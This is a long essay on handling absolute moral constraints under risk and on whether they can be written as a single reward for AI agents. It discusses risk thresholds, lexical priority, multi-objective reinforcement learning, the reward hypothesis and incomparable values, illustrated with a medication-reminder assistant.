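The last column of the table shows the first half of a solution from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). Each outcome gets two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches. The doctor works out the expected value of each score separately and gives deaths lexical priority over headaches. The third drug ranks first because its expected score for deaths, −0.00000001, is the highest of the four.

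This still forbids the drive to the pharmacy, because the drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving one friend with a headache scores (0, −1). The second half of the solution is therefore to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.00000002, the fatal accident is ignored, the drive scores (0, 0), and the driver may go.

Whether an outcome falls below the cut-off can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile and who ignore probabilities below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris is forbidden to fire, because 0.004 is above the cut-off. Doris faces two outcomes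 with a probability of 0.002 each, so she ignores both and may fire.

If an act has enough possible outcomes, all of them can fall below the cut-off, leaving nothing to average. Lee-Stronach avoids this by comparing each outcome with the act's most likely one, which can never be ignored. But which outcomes are ignored still depends on how they are divided. Suppose a test succeeds with probability 0.998 and fails with probability 0.002, and the commander ignores outcomes less than 0.003 times as likely as the most likely one. The failure is about 0.002 times as likely as the success, so the commander ignores it. If the success is divided into two equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 0.499. The failure is then about 0.004 times as likely as either, so the commander has to consider it.

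Barrington's other objections apply however we divide the outcomes. A clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 would rate a vaccine that kills one patient in 100 million and one that kills one in a million as equally good, although the second is a hundred times deadlier. Ignoring an outcome also distorts other decisions. Someone who treats a 1 in 365 chance as zero would refuse to bet a penny on it to win a billion dollars.

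Smith partly answers this by making it permissible, not obligatory, to ignore small risks. The gambler can then accept the bet. But the more serious problem remains, because the clinician is still permitted to choose the deadlier vaccine.

### Improbable or abnormal?

Smith instead proposes that a risk is negligible if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, there must be an explanation, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of consciousness. On this account, such a driver may therefore ignore the possibility of a fatal accident.

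In a version of Smith's example, a pile of 100 million pills contains one poisoned pill, and the rest are painkillers. Picking the poisoned pill at random is about as improbable as the accident, but it needs no special explanation, because a random pick could land on any pill. It is therefore wrong to give a friend a pill from the pile to cure a headache.

Smith ranks outcomes by abnormality, with 0 for the most normal. The rule for combining them is

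ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

Dividing an outcome into parts also divides its probability among them, but under this rule at least one part is always as normal as the whole. Doris therefore can't make the risk negligible just by distinguishing two buildings. Every act also has at least one outcome with rank 0, so there is always an outcome to average. Finer descriptions can still change the result at first, but Smith proves that the result eventually settles.

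The rule also means that negligible risks remain negligible when they add up. If a fatal accident on one drive is too abnormal to consider, so is the possibility of at least one fatal accident in a billion similar drives. This removes the agglomeration problem, but it also excludes deaths that a government should consider when deciding whether to build the roads. At a risk of 1 in 100 million per drive, a billion drives would cause about ten fatal accidents, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The same problem arises for courts if each wrongful conviction would need a special explanation, such as a lying witness.

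Smith acknowledges that the account could let people ignore highly probable outcomes, and calls this troubling. One suggestion is a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. But a single drive and a billion drives have the same degree of abnormality, so the threshold would have to change with the number of drives. The account is also very strict about random choices. Even if only one pill in a billion were poisoned, it would forbid handing one out, no matter how many headaches that would cure.

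### A ceiling on the good

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) takes a different approach, which Barrington describes with an example. Killing someone has a value of −10 million, while the total value of all the ordinary good an act could do approaches 1,000 but never reaches it. The agent maximises expected value. A probability p of killing someone lowers expected value by 10,000,000 × p, which is more than 1,000 whenever p is above 1 in 10,000, so no amount of ordinary good can justify a larger risk. Smaller risks can be worth taking, but they still lower expected value, so the clinician chooses the safer vaccine.

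This also handles the agglomeration problem, provided the ceiling applies to the combined good of both acts. Suppose two acts each have a 0.00008 chance of killing someone, which subtracts 800 points, and each would do 900 points of good on its own, so either is worth doing alone. Once the agent has done one, however, the other can add less than 100 points of good, because the total stays below 1,000, and its risk still subtracts 800. As with the two wires, doing one act changes whether the other is permissible. But the people whom the second act would help might ask why their benefit counts for so little just because the agent has already helped somebody else.

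In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach answers this question by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on whether the agent is also doing wrong. If someone tortures a child to make a society happy, the happiness may count for little or nothing in favour of the act. This is a plausible reason to discount benefits that come from wrongdoing, but it doesn't explain why, when two acts carry the same risk and do the same good, the second act's benefit should count for less than the first's.

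The same paper proves that both the ceiling and lexical priority meet a list of conditions for handling risk, including that some risky acts must be permissible. Lexical priority meets this requirement too easily, because it permits the least risky option when every option carries some risk. But it never allows an agent to take a slightly higher risk for a much greater benefit, as the driver needed to do.

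Barrington objects that the ceiling fails when there are several ranks of duty. Suppose saving lives also has a ceiling, because no number of lives saved may justify a killing. Saving one life is worth 1 million points, and saving any number is worth less than 5 million. A charity director is about to save 5 million lives and could save one more by spending a dollar, which is worth 1 point. After the first life, the other 4,999,999 are together worth less than 4 million points, an average of under 0.8 each, and an additional life is worth even less. The director should therefore keep the dollar rather than save another life, which is absurd.

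### Can the threshold be justified?

Thresholds also look arbitrary, because nothing seems to make 5% a better limit than 6%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to argue that the structure of absolutism itself supplies a non-arbitrary threshold. Option A stochastically dominates option B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, since each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2.

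In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house at the same time.

| Choice | Promise made | No promise made |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

If the probability of a promise is 0.5, helping is certain to score at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of scoring that much. Each has a 50% chance of scoring at least 20, and only helping can score infinity, so helping dominates. If the probability is 0.49, the game has a 51% chance of scoring at least 20 and helping has only 49%, so neither dominates. The threshold in this case is exactly one half, and the infinities cause no trouble because comparing these chances doesn't involve multiplying infinity by anything. The threshold can be lower if the ticket holder isn't sure of enjoying the game, and Tarsney gives a case where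 it is 0.4.

This answer to the charge of arbitrariness is ingenious, but it assumes that keeping a promise is infinitely good as well as that breaking one is infinitely bad. The first assumption seems wrong for many prohibitions, since most people don't do something infinitely good each time they refrain from killing. If the safe option scored 5 in both columns, it would dominate the game only if the promise were certain, because only the game could score 20. Tarsney recognises that the simple argument needs both assumptions, and argues elsewhere that either is enough when agents are also uncertain about other things that affect the value of their options.

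A threshold of one half is also far too lenient for some rules. A judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts this and presents the threshold as a minimum, which absolutists can tighten for other reasons.

Tarsney discusses agglomeration using a case from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. It is permissible to kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who is causing the danger by accident. Each skier's probability of being innocent is just below the threshold, but the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. Tarsney applies the threshold only to single choices, never to combinations, so if the marksman may shoot each skier, he may shoot both. This fits the idea that a side constraint applies to each act separately.

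Even when one bullet would kill both skiers, Tarsney says that the marksman makes two choices if he could have shot them separately. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice, and its risk is over the threshold. He is therefore permitted to kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have used two, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

Tarsney argues that absolutists must draw an awkward line somewhere in a series of cases. If a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so, although at least one innocent death is then 99.996% likely. It seems that one person could also take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, all at once, or by pressing a single button. It then seems to make little difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if the agent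 knows their names. In the last case, the agent kills ten innocent people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least bad step to reject is the one that combines a thousand separate choices into one.

### Barrington's filter

Barrington sets five tests for an absolutist rule. It should forbid large risks of breaking a duty whatever the benefits, and allow small ones for a good enough reason. It should also treat more serious violations as worse, rank a lower risk above a higher one when all else is equal, and let some duties take precedence over others. The table gives Barrington's verdicts.

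| Rule | Forbids large risks | Allows small risks | Counts severity | Prefers lower risk | Ranks duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite penalty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Infinite penalty, small risks ignored | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate scores, small risks ignored (Lee-Stronach) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ceiling on the good (Lazar and Lee-Stronach) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
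| Filter (Barrington) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Smith's later account would also fail the fourth test, since it does not distinguish between two risks when both outcomes are abnormal enough. Stochastic dominance passes that test, because the safer of two otherwise identical vaccines dominates the other. On its own, however, it permits risks that are much too large.

The filter works in two steps. Each outcome has a "duty value", which measures only how badly it violates the agent's duties. The agent discards every act whose expected duty value is below a limit, and then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected total value, which includes the duty value. With one rank of duties, this is a constrained optimisation problem:

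maximise 𝔼[total value], subject to 𝔼[duty value] ≥ −1,000

If a killing scores −10 million, the limit again forbids any risk of killing one person above 1 in 10,000. Driving a car with a 1 in a million chance of killing someone scores −10 and passes the filter. If a crash in another car would also set off the world's nuclear weapons and kill 8 billion people, the same probability gives a score of −80 billion, and the filter rules out driving that car. At the second step, the agent prefers a self-driving car that is safer than the first and otherwise identical, because small risks still count there. If there are several ranks of duty, the agent applies several filters in turn, starting with the highest rank.

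The filter does best on Barrington's tests, but none of them concerns agglomeration. Two acts with expected duty values of −800 each pass separately, but doing both scores −1,600 and fails. Because the filter limits an expected value, it can also give odd results when an agent randomises, like the average constraints in the previous section. An act with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing someone scores −2,000 and fails. A plan to toss a coin and do the act only if it lands heads scores −1,000 and passes. But if the coin lands heads, the agent faces the original risk, and the filter forbids the act.

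Barrington accepts that the filter breaks the axiom of independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. A rule that permits a plan and then forbids carrying it out is hard to follow, even for an absolutist who does not mind breaking the axiom.

A designer can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what period the limit covers. If the assistant may cause at most 0.05 double doses a year on average, it can give 50 reminders a year at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. The prohibition is then absolute only in the sense that no gain in health justifies exceeding the yearly limit. Before each reminder, the assistant could also ask whether the user has already taken the tablet. If that made a double dose ten times less likely, the same limit would allow 500 reminders, enough for one every evening.

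## Can every moral rule be rewritten as a single objective?

Barrington's filter scores each act twice, but some philosophers think one score is always enough. They argue that we can restate any moral theory, however strict its rules, as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, as long as we define "best" to suit the theory. They call this "consequentialising" the theory.

James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that every moral rule can be rewritten as a single objective, and Douglas Portmore developed the argument in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). The method is to count whatever makes an act wrong under a theory as making the outcome worse. If a theory forbids lying, every outcome in which the agent lies ranks below every outcome in which the agent doesn't. An agent who always aims for the highest-ranked outcome will then lie only if every option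 involves a lie.

If an outcome can include everything about the act and the situation, the proof is very short. Define

u(x) = 1 if the theory permits x, and 0 if the theory forbids x

As long as the theory permits at least one option, the options that maximise u are exactly the permitted ones. But this u can't guide anyone, because writing it down requires already knowing what the theory permits. A more useful restatement would rank outcomes once and apply the same ranking in every situation.

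### Whose ranking?

Suppose two home assistants must never lie. In one situation, the first assistant can tell a lie that stops the second from telling one. In another, the roles are reversed. In both situations, either only the first assistant lies (P) or only the second does (Q). In the first situation, the rule requires the first assistant to let Q happen rather than bring about P, so Q must rank above P. In the second, the rule requires the second assistant to let P happen rather than bring about Q, so P must rank above Q. No single ranking of the outcomes can satisfy both requirements.

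In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories can't be consequentialised. He requires a single ranking of outcomes for all agents and times, which the rule against lying doesn't have. A theory that allows dilemmas in which every option is wrong also fails, because any ranking of finitely many options puts at least one at the top. A rule against choosing the most intrusive option available fails too. If the assistant can only nag (C) or make an emotional appeal (D), this rule forbids D, so C must rank above D. If it can also call the carer (E), the rule forbids only E, so C and D must tie.

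Dreier and Portmore avoid the problem with lying by letting the ranking depend on who is acting and when:

agent i at time t maximises uᵢₜ(x)

In each assistant's ranking, its own lie is worse than the other assistant's. This preserves the verdicts of the original rule but changes the explanation. Someone who accepts Nozick's side constraints thinks that lying to the user wrongs the user. In the restated theory, the lie is wrong because it leads to an outcome that ranks low for that assistant at the time.

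The restatement also loses much of what makes consequentialism attractive. Many people find it hard to see how making the world better could be wrong, but this is much easier to see when an act improves the world only according to one agent's ranking. In a related objection, Mark Schroeder argued in 2007 that "good relative to an agent" is a technical notion and doesn't inherit the appeal of ordinary goodness. Dreier can reply that the important division is between theories that give everyone the same aim and theories that don't. This seems right, but it makes the claim that every theory is consequentialist much less interesting.

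For a designer, Brown's point about time matters more than his point about agents. A designer usually writes an objective for one system and can make it count only that system's lies, but an assistant that loses a point for every lie would still tell one today to avoid two tomorrow. Giving tomorrow's lies less weight only changes how many of them would justify a lie today. The designer can prevent this trade by removing lies from the list of actions, but that brings back the constraint that the single objective was meant to replace.

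### Debreu's proof

Lexical priority gives everyone the same clear ranking, but that ranking may still be impossible to express as a number. Suppose autonomy and health can each take any value from 0 to 10, and autonomy has lexical priority. Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can give every combination a real number so that better combinations always get higher numbers.

The proof assumes that such a function exists and derives a contradiction. At any level of autonomy a, full health is better than none, so u(a, 0) is less than u(a, 10). Between any two real numbers there is a fraction, so choose one and call it q(a):

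u(a, 0) < q(a) < u(a, 10)

Now take a slightly higher level of autonomy, a′. Since autonomy has priority, a′ with no health is better than a with full health, so

q(a) < u(a, 10) < u(a′, 0) < q(a′)

Each level of autonomy therefore needs a different fraction. This is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than fractions.

With finitely many options, a large enough weight can replace the priority. Suppose the assistant scores each option as health + r × autonomy, so that r is the ratio of the weights. Saying nothing (A) has the most autonomy, and it beats another option x when

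r > (health of x − health of A) / (autonomy of A − autonomy of x)

The right-hand side is 4/1 for the single reminder (B), 6/5 for C, 9/7 for D, 1 for E and 1/2 for the alarm (F). Any ratio above 4 therefore selects A, as lexical priority for autonomy does.

The required ratio depends on which options are available. The option added earlier, with 9.95 points of autonomy and 9 of health, would raise it to 180. As the possible differences in autonomy get smaller, the required ratio grows without limit. But if every score is a whole number from 0 to 10, any ratio above 10 reproduces the lexical ranking, because a point of autonomy then outweighs the largest possible difference in health.

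Reproducing the whole lexical ranking can require a larger weight than selecting the best option. A ratio of 5 puts A first but ranks the emotional appeal (24) above the alarm (23). Lexical priority ranks the alarm higher because it has 4 points of autonomy and the emotional appeal has 3. The ratio must be above 6 to put all six options in the right order.

### Ethical embedding

Several researchers have turned the idea of a large enough weight into a method for training agents. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call it "ethical embedding". The agent has one reward for its own task, R₀, and another for ethical conduct, Rₑ. They look for the smallest weight w such that an agent trained on

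R₀ + w × Rₑ

does best by behaving as ethically as possible and, among the policies that do so, choosing the one that is best for its task.

A weight on ethics large enough to make every unethical policy lose provably exists under two conditions. The first is that the decision process has finitely many states and actions, so the number of policies that don't randomise is also finite. Each unethical policy falls short on ethics by some amount, so a large enough weight will make it lose. With finitely many policies, one of these weights is the largest, and any weight above it works for all of them. The second condition is that a fully ethical policy exists, meaning one that breaks as few norms as possible and also earns as much credit for praiseworthy acts as possible.

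*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for finding the weight. In the tablet example, with autonomy as the ethical reward, the algorithm would first find A, B, D and E, the options that some positive weights can select. It would then take the two with the most autonomy, A and B, and find the ratio at which they tie, which is 4. It would not need to check D and E, because on the edge of the convex hull the nearest rival always requires the largest ratio.

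Their test case is a small simulated world in which an agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent earns 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. On the ethical side, it loses 1 point for hitting the other agent and gains 1 for using the bin. Three policies can win, depending on the weight:

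| Policy | Score on own task | Ethical score | Ethical weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside, whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

With the weight set at 7.1, a standard learning program settled on the bin within 1,500 practice runs. The paper later gives the weight as 0.71 and the ethical score as 2.4. Those figures would make sense if the ethical rewards were ten times as large, because the weight depends on the scale of the rewards.

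A weight above 7 makes the agent do more than the rule requires. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues discuss supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, and say the agent may throw the rubbish aside if this harms nobody. Yet they define ethical behaviour as always acting in the most praiseworthy way, which they acknowledge may seem too restrictive, so their algorithm rules out the policy that merely avoids hitting anyone. A designer who only wanted the agent to follow the rule could set the weight at 6, but a single total would still not show which acts are duties and which go beyond duty.

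The method also assumes that somebody has already turned the moral value into a correct reward and that the norms never contradict each other. A user who forbids calls to the carer but also requires the assistant to prevent every missed tablet would break the second assumption.

### When safety gets the smallest weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend this approach to several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They treat the agent's own task as one more value, "achievement", which may never rank first. They prove that in any finite decision process, some set of positive weights selects a policy that is best under a given lexical order. Their algorithm finds the smallest suitable weights by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

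The test used a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or crossing bumpy ground. Safety came first, then comfort, then achievement. When the car maximised only achievement, it scored 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy scored 6, 0 and 0, so it avoided every pedestrian and every bump but scored 4 points lower for achievement. It was produced with weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

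Safety therefore has the highest priority but the smallest weight. This does no harm on this map, because the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps. But hitting a pedestrian and crossing a bump each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting, which becomes 5.5 points for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the bump. If a car with the same reward had to do one or the other, and the two options were otherwise equal, it would hit the pedestrian.

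This doesn't contradict the proof, since the algorithm would compute different weights for the new street. But the reward reproduces the priority only in the environment it was computed for. A designer who wants the car to put safety first on other streets has to keep the original ranking and recompute the weights, or choose weights large enough for every street the car might drive on.

Computing the weights also becomes slow as values are added. In an artificial test world with seven positions in each direction, the algorithm took about 6 seconds with four values, 12 minutes with six and nearly 5 hours with seven. It spent almost all of that time finding the policies that are best under some choice of weights. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so it helps only if the learning program finds that policy. Simple programs can find it in small test worlds, but this is often impossible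 in complex environments.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when this is true. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a full record of what an agent observes and does. They prove that a single reward depending only on the current step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

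| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y |
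| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event multiplies the strength of preferences about what follows by a fixed factor, which can't be negative |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a single utility for each whole history. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility, but the agent may need to remember its entire past to compute that reward. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory by making the utility of a history equal to the reward for its first step plus a fixed multiple of the utility of the rest.

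The earlier example of consent breaks the fifth axiom. Sending the user's tablet record to the pharmacist is better than not sending it if the user has agreed, and worse if they have refused. A factor that can't be negative can't reverse a preference, so a reward that depends only on whether the record is sent can't get both cases right. A designer can fix this by recording the user's answer in the state, so the agent still has it when deciding. Bowling and colleagues mention a similar repair for a puzzle in which the right action in one place depends on what the agent does in another. Consequentialisers do much the same when they include more of an act's history in its outcome.

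An average constraint breaks independence, and recording more of the past doesn't restore it. With the earlier average floor of 5 on autonomy, reminders every ten minutes (C) are better than an emotional appeal (D), because only C meets the floor. Mixing each equally with the single reminder (B) reverses the preference. The mixture of B and C averages 5 points of health and 7 of autonomy, and the mixture of B and D averages 6.5 and 6. Both meet the floor, and the mixture of B and D is better because it has more health.

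The same constraint violates continuity. C is better than B, because both meet the floor and C has more health, and B is better than D. Continuity then requires some mixture of C and D to be exactly as good as B. But C has exactly 5 points of autonomy, so any chance of D takes the average below the floor and makes the mixture worse than B. With no chance of D, the mixture is C, which is better than B.

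### Why constraints resist a single reward

Csaba Szepesvári reaches a similar conclusion in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A problem with a single reward always has a policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting point. He describes a constrained problem that has no such policy.

An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step matters. On the right, it always gains 1 point of reward and 1 point on the constrained quantity. On the left, it can stay and get 0 for both, or move and gain 1 point of reward but lose 1 on the constrained quantity. The average of the constrained quantity must not fall below 0. If the agent starts on the left half the time, it should always move, because the gains on the right offset the losses. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it should move with probability 1/3. If it always starts there, it should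 never move.

What the agent should do on the left therefore depends on how often it would have started on the right. Whether it may do some harm now depends on how likely it was to be in a harmless situation instead. That makes sense for a carbon budget but not for an emotional appeal. A single reward cannot express this dependence, which is a weakness if the constraint really concerns an average. If the rule is about how to treat someone tonight, this limitation seems more like a reason not to use an average constraint.

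Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, but he still thinks research on single rewards is useful, because programs that adjust the weight on a constraint as they learn build on that research. In these programs, the reward is a tool for finding the policy, and no fixed reward expresses the goal.

### The best policy or the whole ranking?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward can rank every policy in the same order as a multi-objective rule. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected total on each objective. A single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of those totals gives the same ranking. The table shows what this means for four common rules.

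| Rule | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Lexical priority | Only if the objectives don't really differ, for example because all but one are the same for every policy |
| Maximin | Only if one objective is the lowest for every policy |
| Counting how many thresholds a policy meets | Only if no threshold separates any two policies |
| Maximising one objective subject to a floor on another | Only if the floor makes no difference or both objectives rank policies the same way |

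The result resembles a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person and the group as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member gets the same expected utility from both. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate extend the idea to policies, replacing the members with objectives.

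This is consistent with Rodriguez-Soto's proof that suitable weights exist for any lexical order, because Rodriguez-Soto's method only has to rank the right policy first, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that randomise. Suppose the assistant says nothing (A) with probability 0.901 and otherwise calls the carer (E). Average autonomy is 9.01 and average health is 0.99. Lexical priority for autonomy puts this lottery above the single reminder, which has 9 and 4, but a weighted sum does so only if the ratio of autonomy's weight to health's is above 301. Lotteries with a smaller advantage in autonomy need a higher ratio, so no fixed weight ranks them all correctly, although any ratio above 4 still puts A first.

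Skalse and Abate concede that some reward can always make a particular policy the best one, provided the policy doesn't randomise or depend on the past. For example, the reward could be the earlier function u, which is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. They want the reward to rank all the policies correctly because learning programs rarely find the best policy in complex environments. If the assistant's program finds only the emotional appeal and the alarm, a ratio of 5 makes it choose the emotional appeal, which violates the intended priority. This is a good reason to rank more than the best policy, though a designer could reasonably settle for a reward that correctly orders the policies the program is likely to find.

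Their paper also identifies goals that depend on what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to where it started. A reward based on what happens can't generally express this, because two agents may do exactly the same things when only one of them could have gone back. Moral rules often have this form. For example, the user might want to be able to cancel any call to the carer, even if they never cancel one.

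### Keeping the priority without one number

If lexical priority conflicts with the continuity axiom, a designer can drop that axiom and keep the others. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can still be represented by expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to choices over many steps.

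They focus mainly on a case with one disastrous outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a chance of disaster, however small, is worse than any lottery without one. Safe outcomes then get the pair (0, u), where u is their ordinary utility, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). The agent first compares policies by their probability of avoiding disaster, and considers ordinary utility only if those probabilities are equal. In their illustration, an agent gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but takes the more rewarding route when both are equally dangerous.

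If future scores are suitably discounted, a lexical decision process always has a policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting point. The same is true of a problem with a single reward, but not of one with an average constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that lexical priority violates only continuity, while average constraints also violate independence.

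This makes lexical priority easier to follow consistently, but it doesn't solve the problem of small risks, because the assistant could still never give a reminder that might cause a double dose. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexical objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that these goals may be less common in practice.

### Does a reward leave out the reasons?

A reward that always leads to the right act may still leave out why the act is right. Rodriguez-Soto's method makes ethical behaviour serve the agent's own interest. The agent takes the rubbish to the bin because the weight on the ethical reward is 7.1, and at a weight of 5 it would throw the rubbish at its neighbour.

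In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people act virtuously only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character. By this standard, someone who tells the truth only because it benefits them does what an honest person would do, but isn't honest. A critic in this tradition can say that reward training teaches an agent to treat every good act as a means to reward.

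In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz (2025) tries to build reasons into an agent's training. The agent learns a set of reasons that link morally relevant facts to obligations, and improves this set through feedback on particular cases. It then pursues its ordinary task while keeping to the obligations it has derived. This is an early implementation with initial experiments, so it is too soon to know how well it would work outside simple settings.

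The tablet example shows why reasons could matter in practice. Suppose the designer penalises all calls to the carer because users usually object to them. If the user asks the assistant to call, the penalty still counts against the call, even though the reason for it no longer applies. An agent that had learned that the user's objection is the reason not to call would no longer have that reason to hold back.

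A defender of rewards can correctly answer that the designer should have penalised only unwanted calls, which meets the objection in this case. But the designer must know why calls are usually wrong to write that reward, so the reward depends on those reasons even if the agent never represents them. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a single number captures everything in a moral theory.

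This argument is weaker as an objection to using rewards in training. The user needs the assistant to respect their decisions reliably, including in situations the designer didn't foresee, whether or not it deserves moral praise for doing so. A well-tested reward might achieve that. An assistant that acts on reasons also still needs a way to rank them. If the user's wishes are a reason to stay silent and their health is a reason to speak, the assistant has to know which reason is stronger, or what to do if neither is.

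## What happens when values cannot be ranked against each other?

Many philosophers think that when neither of two reasons is stronger, they still may not be equally strong. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Neither choice seemed better, but they didn't seem equally good either, because a slightly better chance of being useful as a soldier probably wouldn't have settled the matter.

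In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls a choice hard when each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The designer of the home assistant may face such a choice. The user's daughter prefers a single reminder (B), her brother prefers an emotional appeal (D), and each has a rule for ranking the two options. After listening to both, the designer thinks neither option is better.

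### Incommensurable, incomparable or undominated?

Values are incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Chang points out that this alone doesn't make a choice between them hard. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison between them holds. Options can only be compared in some respect, such as what would be best for the user tonight. Without one that applies to both, the question may not even make sense, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than a fried egg.

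A choice can also be easy when neither option dominates the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better in one respect, so neither dominates, yet nobody would hesitate. In the tablet case, saying nothing (A) and the earlier option with 9.95 for autonomy and 9 for health can both be on the Pareto front, but few people would find it hard to choose between them.

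Writers define these terms differently. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good, which is close to what Chang means by a hard choice.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that such options exist works by improving one of them slightly. Call the improved reminder B+. It uses a voice the user finds easier to hear, and scores 4.5 for health instead of 4, with autonomy still at 9. The argument then runs:

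1. Neither B nor D is better than the other.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than D.
4. If B and D were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than D. B+ would then be better than D, which contradicts step 3, so B and D are not equally good.

Chang traces the argument to a 1974 paper by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. She adds that the improvement must be in the respect that matters to the comparison. Adding a free biscuit to the reminder wouldn't count, because the designer is comparing the options on health and autonomy. The change must also be large enough for the person to be sure it is an improvement.

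The argument is valid, so any doubt must concern its premises. Steps 1 and 3 are claims about how things are, but the designer starts from how things seem. Chang cites research by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that people do make judgements of this kind, but those judgements could be wrong.

### From one weight to a range

No single weight can represent the designer's judgement. B and D tie only when the weight on health, w, is 6/11, and at that weight B+ beats D. Every rule that gives each option one number has the same problem, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

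The designer can instead accept a range of weights, and rank one option above another only if it has the higher total at every weight in the range. Wang proposes a version of this, based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the acceptable rankings in one person's mind to the members of a jury. The jury ranks two options only if it is unanimous. Suppose the designer accepts any w from 0.45 to 0.7:

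| Option | Total at w = 0.45 | Total at w = 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: says nothing | 5.5 | 3 | Worse than B |
| B: one reminder | 6.75 | 5.5 | Remains |
| C: reminders every ten minutes | 5.45 | 5.7 | Worse than D |
| D: emotional appeal | 5.7 | 7.2 | Remains |
| E: alerts the carer | 4.5 | 7 | Worse than D |
| F: alarm | 3.55 | 3.3 | Worse than B |

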